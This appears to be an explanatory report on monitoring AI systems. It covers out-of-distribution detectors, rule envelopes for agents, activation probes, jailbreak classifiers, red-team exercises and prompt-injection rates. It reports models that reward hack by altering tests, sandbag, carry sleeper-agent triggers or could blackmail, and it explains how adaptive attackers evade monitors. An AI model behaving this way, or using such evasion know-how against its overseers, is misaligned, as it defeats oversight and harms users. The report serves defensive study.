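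Here f(x) stands for the email's features and μ_k for the average features of training emails of type k. The matrix Σ describes how much each feature normally varies and how the features vary together. Suppose there are only two features, which vary independently with standard deviations of 4 and 0.5. An email 4 units from the average in only the first feature scores (4/4)² = 1. An email 2 units from the average in only the second scores (2/0.5)² = 16, so it counts as much stranger, although it is closer to the average in ordinary distance.

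A company can compute the maximum softmax probability from the model's output alone, but it needs access to the inner layers and a set of familiar examples to compute the Mahalanobis distance. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, also point out that researchers designed most such detectors for image classification and very few for harder tasks, such as finding an object within a picture.

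### Near and far inputs

For a classifier trained on photographs of animals, researchers call images of house numbers far out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs because they look nothing like the training data. Photographs of an animal species that was missing from the training data are near OOD inputs, which are usually harder to detect. Benchmark collections such as OpenOOD report results for the two separately because the average can be good even when results on near OOD inputs are poor.

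Dario and colleagues directly varied how unfamiliar the inputs were. They trained a small network to find the runway in images taken from an aircraft about to land, using 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. Their test set had 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They also made altered copies of the test images with fog, blur, random noise or extra brightness, each at three strengths. One of their monitors measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and number of edges. It flagged an image if any of these four measurements was extreme compared with the training images.

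This monitor flagged 19% of the unaltered test images, 40% of those with light fog, 79% with medium fog and 95% with heavy fog. It flagged nearly every image with even the weakest noise. But it failed to detect light and medium blur of a type that resembles frosted glass. It flagged 20% and 19% of these images, about the same as without blur, while the runway network's error rate rose from 20% to 27% and then 39%. The blur presumably altered features that the network relied on without much changing the four properties that the monitor measured.

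### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

In *Out-of-distribution detection is not all you need* (2023), Joris Guérin and colleagues object to the whole experimental design. As Dario and colleagues, who include Guérin, summarise the argument, unfamiliarity is at best a rough substitute for error, a point Ferreira and colleagues also make. A monitor should instead detect inputs outside the model's scope, meaning the set of inputs on which that model is accurate enough. Two models trained on the same data can have different scopes. Researchers should therefore test whether a monitor flags the model's mistakes, whichever dataset the inputs came from.

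The landing study did this with three monitors. Besides the one for image properties, a second checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the conditions the system was designed for, such as a distance of at most three nautical miles. The third read internal values from the last layer of the runway network and flagged any outside the ranges recorded when the network was right. The study counted an error when the network missed the runway, reported a false one or located it too imprecisely, which happened on 20.2% of the unaltered test images. The rates below are derived from the study's published results.

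| Monitor | Errors flagged | Correct results flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position and angle | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Internal values | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% | 24% |

A monitor that flagged images at random would be correct about 20% of the time, because that is the network's error rate. The two monitors that never inspect the network hardly improved on this, which strongly supports Guérin's objection. All three monitors together caught almost half of the errors but also rejected 39% of the correct results. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors leave the system available too rarely for safety-critical use.

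The results on altered images support the use of familiarity checks. Under the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images. The monitor for image properties flagged all of these errors, while the one for internal values flagged only about 6%. The internal values come from the same network that the noise disrupts, so a monitor that relies on them can fail along with it. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend running the familiarity check first and using the internal values only on images that pass. This policy is cautious, since under the weakest noise the network was still right on 68% of images and the familiarity check rejected nearly all of them. Dario and colleagues find that acceptable because such conditions are rare, but at an airport with frequent fog the check would reject too many images that the network could classify correctly.

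*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, the 2025 paper cited earlier, accepts unfamiliarity as a target but argues that the usual scores measure something else. Some measure how uncertain the classifier is, and others measure distance between features that the network learned for a different purpose. An email that complains about a late parcel and also asks for a refund may get 50% for each type. Its softmax probability makes it look unfamiliar, but the company receives such emails every day. A job application may share enough vocabulary with product questions to get a confident classification. The network was trained only to tell three types of email apart, which did not require it to learn what distinguishes them from job applications. According to the paper, larger models and more training data do not remove this mismatch.

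The mismatch matters less under Guérin's standard. The email that is half complaint and half refund request is familiar, but the classifier may well get it wrong, so an alarm could be useful. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed their baseline for detecting misclassified inputs as well as unfamiliar ones. The job application remains a problem under either standard, because the classifier gives it a wrong label with high confidence.

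### Predicting harm instead

An error in one component may not harm anyone. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) study physical systems, such as cars, that a neural network controls. They first trained a small network to keep a pole upright on a moving cart in a standard simulation, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. Many of these changes produced movements very unlike those in training, which would have triggered an OOD detector, but the network often still kept the pole upright.

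Their monitor therefore predicts where the system will be over the next five time steps and calculates a safety margin, for instance the predicted distance to the nearest wall minus the smallest distance allowed. It raises an alarm if this margin is smaller than the prediction's likely error. To estimate that error under new conditions, it uses adaptive conformal prediction, which adjusts the error allowance after each outcome:

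$$\delta_{t+1}=\delta_t+\gamma(\delta-e_t)$$

Here δ is the share of outcomes that may fall outside the allowance, which Lin and colleagues set to 10%, and γ is the size of the adjustment, 0.005. The term e_t is 1 if the latest outcome fell outside and 0 otherwise. Each outcome outside the allowance lowers δ_t by 0.0045, which makes the allowance wider, and each outcome inside raises δ_t by 0.0005. These changes balance when one outcome in ten falls outside, so in the long run the allowance holds 90% of the time, however conditions change. This is only an average over time, so failures could still cluster at a sharp corner, where they matter most.

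A wide allowance causes false alarms. Lin and colleagues reduce them by saving the situations that the monitor predicted badly and training additional predictors on those situations. The monitor then uses whichever predictor best fits the current situation.

In one test, a simulated model car drove around a square of corridors with five of its 21 laser distance readings missing. Prediction without an error allowance caught 48% of the safety violations, and nearly all of its alarms were real. The adaptive allowance raised the detection rate only to 56%. Adding the additional predictors raised it to 94% and lengthened the average warning from 2.91 steps to 4.75, but only 76% of the alarms were real. On a simulated race track with five other cars, the full method caught 98% of violations, compared with 82% for the simpler prediction, but a smaller share of its alarms were real (59% compared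 with 71%).

The 94% applies to a condition the monitor had already learned about, because the additional predictors were trained on runs with the same readings missing. The 56% is a better guide to how the monitor would handle a condition it is meeting for the first time. Lin and colleagues also assume that the monitor knows the exact positions of the car and every obstacle, even when the car's own sensors are failing. Their method also needs a numerical measure of safety, such as the distance to a wall, and a refund agent has no equally obvious measure of how close it is to a mistake.

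### What is unfamiliar to a language model?

The runway network was trained on 6,410 images, and its developers can compare any new image with them. A large language model is trained on a sizeable part of the public internet, and few developers publish exactly what they used. The refund company therefore cannot check whether the wholesaler's form resembles something in the training data. Even if it could, it would not learn much, because the model may have been trained on thousands of return forms without ever having to decide which number on one of them to pay out.

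The company can instead compare new emails with its own tests, but tests have gaps too. In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025) criticise the common practice of setting aside part of a dataset for testing, because that part usually varies less than the data in real use. They recommend treating each new case in use as another test. Since nobody knows the correct answer yet, the monitor has to use a surrogate, a measurable quantity that tends to change when performance does.

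For agents, the baseline must also cover whole sequences of actions, and it can go out of date after the tests. Few researchers have studied how baselines go out of date. *Beyond Component Testing* reviews 262 papers, of which 105 deal mainly with how agents behave and only 14 with whether evidence about agents stays valid over time.

### Checking actions against written rules

A company can avoid the question of what is familiar by writing down what the agent may do. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, define an "operational envelope" for this. The agent's record is a sequence of situations s and actions a. It stays within the envelope if the following conditions hold at every step i:

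$$a_i\in P,\qquad \text{domain}(s_i)\subseteq D,\qquad \varphi(s_i)\ \text{for all }\varphi,\qquad \gamma(s_i,a_i)\ \text{for all }\gamma$$

P is the set of permitted actions, and D is the set of subjects that the agent may deal with. Each φ is a safety rule about the situation, and each γ is a regulation about taking a particular action in a particular situation. In their example, an agent that looks for money laundering at a bank may flag a transaction, file a report or pass the case to a person, but it may not approve a loan. One of its safety rules forbids telling customers that the bank has reported them.

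Tuan and Sanyal use the envelope to generate tests before deployment, but software could also check the same conditions at each step the deployed agent takes. For the refund agent, P might contain reading an email, looking up an order, paying a refund and sending a reply. The first attempt to change a supplier's bank details would then raise an alarm, even if the email looked ordinary. The wholesaler's form is harder to catch, because a rule that only limits a refund to the order total would still let the agent refund 180 euros for one broken cup. Catching this requires a rule about the price of the item.

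Checking steps one at a time can also miss problems that only appear across several steps. For example, five refunds of 150 euros to the same customer are each under a 200-euro limit, but they total 750 euros. The check catches them only if s includes a running total, so whoever writes the rules has to anticipate the need for one.

A correct rule can also fail when it is applied to incorrect data. Tuan and Sanyal describe a trial at a Vietnamese bank in which an agent processing new customers missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a faulty setting removed the accents from Vietnamese names. It is also hard to test every rule. In a pilot across four industries, tests generated from formal descriptions of the regulations covered 48.3% of the legal requirements, compared with 33.1% for tests based on imagined types of user. These figures measure test coverage and do not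 give a detection rate for live rule-checking.

### Profiles of normal tool use

Instead of writing rules, the company can learn from past sessions which action usually follows which. Suppose that after reading an email, the agent looks up the order in 98% of cases and pays a refund immediately in 0.1%. After a look-up it pays a refund in 60% of cases, and after a refund it sends a reply in 99%. A simple score adds up the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

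$$\text{surprise}=-\sum_i \ln p(a_i\mid a_{i-1})$$

The usual sequence of reading, looking up, refunding and replying scores about 0.5. An agent that refunds straight after reading scores 6.9 for that step alone. Longer sessions have higher totals, so the company should compare sessions of similar length or use the average score per step.

A payment to a fraudster after an ordinary look-up also scores 0.5, because this profile contains only the names of the tools. Adding amounts and account numbers would make the fraud more visible, but most combinations of amount and account occur only once, so nearly every honest refund would also look new. *Skynet* and *Trajectory Guard* use neural networks to learn richer profiles, which can help when many cases are similar but not identical, though the company still has to decide which differences should count.

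### How activation probes work

An activation probe looks for a pattern inside the model. It multiplies each internal value h by a weight w, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold τ:

$$s=w_1h_1+w_2h_2+\dots+w_nh_n,\qquad\text{alarm if } s>\tau$$

One way to find the weights is to average the internal values over examples of the unwanted behaviour and subtract the average over contrasting examples. Suppose there are three values, averaging (2, 1, 0) in sessions where the agent cheats and (0, 1, 1) in honest ones. The weights are then (2, 0, −1). The second value gets no weight because its average is the same in both groups. The cheating average scores 4 and the honest average −1, so a natural threshold is halfway between them, at 1.5. A new step with values (1.5, 3, 0.2) scores 2.8 and raises an alarm. In a large model, each layer has thousands of values for every word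 or part of a word. The model computes them anyway, so the probe adds very little computation.

In an early experiment, Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models that its researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave when a hidden trigger appeared. The researchers derived the probes' weights from general contrasts, such as a model answering yes or no when asked whether it was doing something dangerous, and used no information about the trigger or the misbehaviour. The probes still predicted the misbehaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. But these models had learned one sharply defined switch between good and bad behaviour, and a model that goes wrong by accident may not have a similar switch.

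A probe may also respond to the wrong difference between its examples. If every example of misconduct comes from a tense situation, the probe may detect tension instead. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* tested whether three methods could warn of harmful text or actions before a model produced them, using three families of models. One method perfectly separated a specially trained model from the original, but the separation came from how the researchers had built the comparison. Another used internal patterns for emotions in a scenario where the model could commit blackmail. None of the three gave dependable advance warning, because each failed a check of whether it generalised to other cases or responded specifically to the harmful action.

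The main alternative is to have a second language model read what the agent writes. Engels, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks this is usually better. He favours probes where cost and speed matter, and possibly for behaviour such as deception, where the text may mislead. In a comparison by Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, probes and simple classifiers based on word frequencies outperformed language-model monitors on six of nine tasks. The word-frequency classifiers have no access to the model's internal state, so at least part of the advantage probably came from training on examples of each task.

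### Probes for reward hacking

The largest recent use of probes on agents concerns reward hacking. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) use the term for behaviour that gets a high score without solving the task as intended. For example, a programming agent might alter a test so that a faulty program passes. If the refund company scored its agent by the number of complaints closed, the agent might close complaints without reading them.

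*Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes experiments with three of the most capable open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max. Goodfire ran them on three common agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts, depending on the model and benchmark. Typical cases included reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution when told to work one out. Some of these behaviours, such as a model noting that it is in a test, are much milder than altering the test.

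The researchers found the internal pattern by subtracting averages, as in the example above, using short artificial pieces of code. To check what it represented, they searched ordinary internet text for the passages that activated it most. One described computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use, and another described a program that hid information in an image to cheat at reconstructing the original. Since neither passage resembles the code used to find the pattern, the pattern seems to represent something like gaming a measure. Goodfire's title uses "know" in the sense of having such a representation, which does not require the model to be aware of anything.

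According to Goodfire, the resulting probes detect reward hacking effectively, generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that language models miss when they read the chain of thought. The comparison with language models is most informative when both monitors have the same false-alarm rate. The high base rate of cheating makes a larger share of any monitor's alarms correct.

That advantage may not last. Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. False alarms are already a problem for language-model auditors. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which such auditors caught about 98% of reward hacking in agents' logs, but only 40% of their alarms were real. The auditors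 also caught 71% to 81% of sandbagging cases, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, but all of those cases were artificial.

Models also change after someone builds a probe for them. Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, tested a related monitor that tracks how a simplified summary of the model's internal state changes as it works. Qu built the monitor on an early version of a coding model, without using model-produced examples of reward hacking. Further training made reward hacking more common, and the unchanged monitor detected it and located it in the output. This is encouraging for companies whose vendors update their models often, but the result covers only one coding model and one kind of misbehaviour. A vendor may also replace a model with an entirely different one, whose internal values have no fixed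 relation to the old ones.

Using a monitor's results in training can make the monitor less reliable. If developers penalise every attempt that the monitor flags, they also indirectly reward cheating that it fails to flag. Hu and colleagues warn that a monitor that works at the start of training can miss cheating by the end. They instead confine what the model learns from flagged attempts to a separate set of parameters, which they remove after training. In small models with simple monitors, this also prevented some reward hacks that the monitors had missed. A company that uses a probe to monitor a model it has bought would want to know whether the developer used a similar probe in training. If so, good results from the company's probe could mean either that the cheating has stopped or that it has become harder to detect.

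### From benchmarks to live use

A benchmark counts cases separately, so its error rate doesn't show how errors would be spread over a continuous stream of inputs. The landing study treats each image independently, and its combined monitors reject 39% of correct results. During a real approach, neighbouring images are very similar, so rejections could be spread out or clustered. The runway position could disappear briefly during every landing, which a pilot might tolerate, or the system could be useless for about two landings in five and work normally for the rest. Because of the similarity between images, Dario and colleagues kept all pictures of a runway in the same part when they divided their data. A random division would have put nearly identical pictures in both training and validation, and made the results look better than they were.

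The choice of unfamiliar inputs also limits a benchmark. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest testing whether a monitor flags artificially altered data, which is much easier than assembling every situation that may occur. But the frosted blur shows how much the result depends on which alterations are used. The image-property monitor would have scored almost perfectly on a test with only noise and heavy fog. Similarly, if the refund company tested its monitor only on emails full of spelling mistakes, it wouldn't learn whether the monitor flags a neatly printed form with the total in the wrong place.

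Setting a threshold is also harder for the company than for a researcher, who can choose one after seeing how the scores of both groups are distributed. The company has to choose before it has seen the deviations, and then decide whether to adjust the threshold as the agent, its tools and its customers change. A false-alarm rate measured on last spring's emails may not hold during the Christmas season, even if the agent makes no more mistakes than before.

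In a benchmark, the researchers also know which cases the monitor missed, whereas a company learns of missed cases only if someone complains or looks for them. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues advise storing records from every monitored part of the system, so that engineers can study failures that raised no alarm and adjust the monitors. Someone then has to read a sample of the sessions that looked normal, so the monitor saves less work than intended.

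## Experiments on detecting adversarial inputs

Unlike the wholesaler with its unusual form, a fraudster can adjust to the refund company's monitor. Researchers call such an attacker "adaptive". For unfamiliar inputs, a detection rate is an average over whatever happens to arrive, but an adaptive attacker can choose inputs that the monitor misses. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of last year's prompt injections, and the 1% it misses share some feature. An attacker who discovers that feature will send only emails that have it, and the detection rate will drop towards zero even though the monitor hasn't changed.

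A monitor also has fewer chances to detect an attack than a lasting fault. In *TERMon*, Sateesan and Dushku (2026) built a monitor for small devices that classify images. It checks eight numbers for each image, such as the average brightness and the highest probability the classifier assigns to any class. Damage to the device's memory affects every later image, so the monitor can wait for several unusual images in a row before raising an alarm, but an adversarial image may appear only once. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the monitor reliably detected memory damage that made the classifier less accurate. At the same rate, it could not separate most adversarial images from normal ones, even though the attacks were not designed to evade it.

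### From altered photographs to prompt injection

Research on adversarial inputs grew quickly after 2013, when researchers found that imperceptible changes to a photograph could make a neural network misclassify it. Over the following decade, detectors that did well on fixed sets of attacks often failed against attackers who adapted to them, and Tramèr's theorem showed that many of the claims made for these detectors had been implausible. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) cites an assessment that thousands of papers on robust computer vision had brought "limited progress".

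Language models gave attackers new targets, and jailbreaks became common after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Prompt injection got its name the same year. A jailbroken chatbot produces forbidden text, but a successful injection can make an agent send a payment. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers on the security of such agents and found 3.9 times as much work on attacks as on defences. About 66% of the papers dealt mainly with what agents read, and under 5% with what agents do.

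### Checking requests and answers

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but no training so far stops every jailbreak, so many also add classifiers, which are often smaller language models. An input classifier checks the request before the main model answers. It can prevent any harmful output, but it has to classify the request without access to the answer. An output classifier checks the answer. Waiting for a complete answer would make a chatbot slow, so a streaming classifier computes a new score after every token (a word or part of a word) and stops the answer once the score passes a threshold, though the user may already have read the text before that point.

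Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a system at Anthropic with one classifier of each kind. To get enough training examples, they first wrote a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about permitted and forbidden content. For instance, the model may explain school chemistry but not help anyone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then wrote requests and answers for every category. The researchers translated and paraphrased these, rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, and had a model generate further attacks. They also added harmless text from contractors to reduce false alarms. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new data.

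The output classifier learns to predict from each partial answer whether the complete answer will be harmful. Because a single high score stops the answer, later training focuses on the highest score so far in that answer.

On a sample of requests from human testers, a model with ordinary safety training gave harmful answers 14% of the time. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The 14% rate was low, probably because many testers had changed the meaning of their questions while trying to get them past the classifiers.

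Anthropic invited 405 people to a red-team exercise, in which participants attack a system to find its weaknesses, to test a model protected by a classifier. About 183 of them were active. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field. The exercise used ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months and submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. One had seemed to succeed, but only because a programming error sent users up to 128 extra tokens after the classifier had raised an alarm.

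However, this prototype refused about 44% of all traffic on Anthropic's chatbot service, so it was unusable in practice. Sharma and colleagues then built a cheaper version with rules about chemical weapons. It blocked over 95% of a set of machine-generated jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model alone. It increased computing costs by 23.7%. It also increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, but this increase was not statistically significant. People had spent thousands of hours testing the prototype, but had not yet tested the cheaper version to the same extent.

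In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a model protected by these classifiers. Anthropic counted 339 participants, over 300,000 chats and roughly 3,700 hours of work in a week. For five days, nobody got past all eight questions. On the last two days four participants did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The task was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although a company could normally change them in response to the attacks it saw.

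### Cheap screening and a stronger check

Some harmful answers look innocent unless they are read together with the request. The 2025 system checked the two separately, which later testing showed was a weakness. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which repeatedly rechecks the request alongside the answer as the answer is generated. This used 50% more compute, so they looked for ways to run it on fewer conversations.

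Their final version is a cascade. An activation probe screens everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier. The system then combines both scores:

$$z=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the combined score is 0.65, so a strongly suspicious score from one can outweigh a mildly reassuring score from the other. The combination beat either score alone. It also beat a pair of ordinary classifiers, presumably because the probe and a classifier make less similar mistakes than two classifiers do.

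Cunningham and colleagues tested four designs. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever one attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

| System | Computing cost compared with the first | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team attempts | Traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
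| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 28% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly saves compute, and Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the model. Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals, but that compares the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 rate of 0.38%. Refusals fell by only about a third compared with the rebuilt older design in the table, and they were even lower with the two designs in between.

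The gain in security is harder to measure because so few attempts succeeded. If the final system were as vulnerable as the first, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of finding at most one. For the exchange classifier, the corresponding chance of finding at most two is about 21%. Both systems are probably more secure than the first, but these counts alone are weak evidence of that.

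### Google's probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, the Google DeepMind paper on two-threshold cascades cited earlier, studies probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of their probes on short requests, but users can attach whole codebases, which may reach a million tokens. Averaging a probe's score over such an input hides a short harmful passage. For example, if ten consecutive tokens score 5 and the rest of a million score 0, the average is 0.00005. A probe can instead average the scores in every stretch of ten consecutive tokens and keep the highest average, which here is 5. But a long harmless text contains many stretches that may score high by chance.

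Both problems appeared in the experiments. A simple averaging probe missed 99% of long attacks. A probe that used the highest recent average missed only 2% but flagged 14% of long harmless inputs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* recommends a design that also learns how much weight to give each token. This probe missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless inputs. The table compares it with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that read the same requests as text.

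| Result | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Newly rewritten attacks missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Ordinary short requests flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |

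The probe's results are impressive overall, given that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The gap between 2.4% and 42.5% shows how much a detection rate depends on the choice of attacks. Another language model produced the newly rewritten attacks by disguising each harmful request once, with no feedback from the probe. An attacker who could observe the probe's decisions and keep trying might do better still. The researchers acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

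The results also depend on how a company weighs its errors. Google's researchers chose thresholds by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Anthropic was more cautious with Claude Fable 5.1, which has strong hacking abilities. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic gave its cybersecurity classifiers a wide safety margin, knowing they would block some harmless work.

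### Protecting agents

Jailbreak detectors are designed to catch malicious users, but the refund agent's user is the company itself, and the danger comes from the emails. Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one long text. Developers therefore mark where each part comes from and train the model to follow the company's instructions and treat emails, web pages and files only as information. The model still reads the untrusted text, though, and may follow instructions in it.

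The company can enforce part of this separation with ordinary software. For example, the payment program could take the account number from the order database and ignore any number that the agent supplies. Then even a convincing injection could not send the money to a stranger. A fraudster could still use an injection to get the agent to refund their own order, even though it arrived in perfect condition.

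Another safeguard is to hold each tool call until a monitor has checked it. The monitor could be a list of rules, such as Tuan and Sanyal's operational envelope, or a second language model. If the second model receives the proposed payment and the order but not the email, the injected text cannot influence it directly, but it also cannot assess whether the customer's complaint justifies the refund. Checking every call also slows the agent down, so a company might check only payments and let the agent look up orders freely.

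Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, tried to reduce the computation needed for continuous checking. They work at Reflection AI, whose language model Beam can act as an agent, and they wanted to stop users from using it for hacking, as attackers did with Anthropic's coding agent in the 2025 espionage campaign. Their probe reads Beam's internal state at every token and keeps a running summary of earlier tokens. A language model divided the training records into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and labelled over a million of them. A chunk can include both a harmful tool call and the reasoning before it, so an alarm raised before the call counts as correct.

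With thresholds that flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks. A monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to read the text detected 72.7%. Running the probe on one additional graphics processor reduced Beam's output speed by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users. The harmless sessions were deliberately difficult, but a 5% false-alarm rate would still be far too high for the refund company, which would get 50,000 false alarms a year. The labelling model left uncertain chunks unlabelled, so the 93.1% excludes many of the hardest cases.

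Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that human testers had developed against Beam. The estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56% when they counted every attack flagged by the end of the response as blocked. A flag that late may not help if the agent has already acted. The attackers also had no chance to adapt to the probe, since their attacks were only replayed.

### Measured rates of prompt injection

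AI companies now publish success rates for prompt injection in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. VentureBeat reports that when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, operated a web browser, 31.5% of attempts succeeded without additional safeguards and 0.5% succeeded with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successes against its successor, Opus 5, in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In September 2026, Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 (Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards) was its most robust model so far on an outside benchmark of injections hidden in material that an agent reads.

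These are large improvements, but the true success rate could be above zero even with no successes in 129 scenarios. If 2.3% of similar scenarios were vulnerable, there would be a 5% chance of finding none among 129.

OpenAI reports separate figures for direct injections, in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions, and indirect ones, which arrive through a tool. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, about 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, while the average for indirect ones was 3.77%. The indirect figure is the relevant one for an agent that reads strangers' emails. The direct figure may also understate the risk, because the attacks came from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI built to find weaknesses, and OpenAI had used its injections to train GPT-5.6. The low rate shows that this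 training worked against GPT-Red, but other attackers may use different approaches.

Comparing attack success rates from different tests can be misleading, even within one company. In an earlier Anthropic browser test, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 without safeguards, about a quarter of the later figure for Opus 4.8. The attacks had probably improved, because Opus 4.8 is newer and did better than its recent predecessors on the later, harder test. Success rates also vary with the environment: VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted programming environment, but the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through the screen.

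### What happens after many attempts

A low success rate for each attempt does not protect against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A fraudster who sends 100 emails to the refund company will probably succeed at least once. An injection on a public web page can reach 100 attempts with no further effort from its author, because each agent that reads the page counts as an attempt.

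Real attack attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks in a Gray Swan test succeeded against this model 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If attempts were independent, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. We would expect this difference if some situations are easy to exploit and others very hard. Suppose, for example, that half of all situations are immune and attempts in the other half succeed 2% of the time. The average success rate is 1%, but the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is only 43%, and more attempts can never raise it above 50%.

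The formula can also underestimate the risk because it treats p as constant, whereas an adaptive attacker's tenth attempt may be much better than the first. Companies should therefore measure the success rate after many attempts instead of calculating it from the single-attempt rate.

Monitoring can interrupt the series. Suppose each of the fraudster's attempts has a 1% chance of success, and each failure has a 20% chance of raising an alarm that leads the company to block the account. The chance that the fraudster succeeds before being blocked is

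$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.99\times 0.2}\approx 4.8\%$$

Even a monitor that misses four out of five failed attempts makes a large difference. But a fraudster who opens ten accounts has about a 39% chance of succeeding with at least one, unless the company recognises that the accounts are linked.

### Learning from the first few attacks

A company can also accept that some attacks will succeed at first, and update its defences as soon as it notices them. Peng and colleagues tested this with six types of jailbreak against three language models from 2023 and 2024. They gave the defence one successful example of each type. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 similar attacks per type, which the researchers used to improve the defence in five ways.

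The best method was to retrain the input classifier on the generated attacks together with harmless requests. This reduced the success rate more than 240-fold for new attacks of the same types and more than 15-fold for unseen variants. It hardly increased refusals of harmless requests, although the harmless training examples and the refusal test came from the same collection of conversations. Automatically written text patterns, a form of signature detection, also worked well against attacks of the same types but much less so against variants. For the retrained classifier, generating more examples helped far more than using a more capable model to write them.

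Peng and colleagues assume that somebody identifies successful attacks afterwards, and how quickly this happens can matter more than how good the update is. Suppose a new injection gets fraudsters 30 refunds a day, and the refund company takes three days to notice and one day to retrain its classifier. It pays out 120 fraudulent refunds before the update. A 15-fold reduction then leaves two a day, and a 240-fold reduction leaves one every eight days. Noticing the attack a day earlier would prevent 30 refunds, as many as the 240-fold reduction would prevent in 16 days beyond what the 15-fold reduction does.

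The experiment covered only one round of adaptation, with variants that the researchers had prepared in advance. Real attackers would respond to the new defence, and the company would have to update it again. Rapid response also offers little protection when the first successful attack does most of the damage, as with a single large transfer to a fake supplier.

### What a limited red-team exercise can establish

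One successful attack proves that a system is vulnerable, but a series of failed attacks shows only that the people involved could not easily find a weakness in the time they had. The public found no universal jailbreak in the first five days of Anthropic's demonstration, so a five-day test would have found none.

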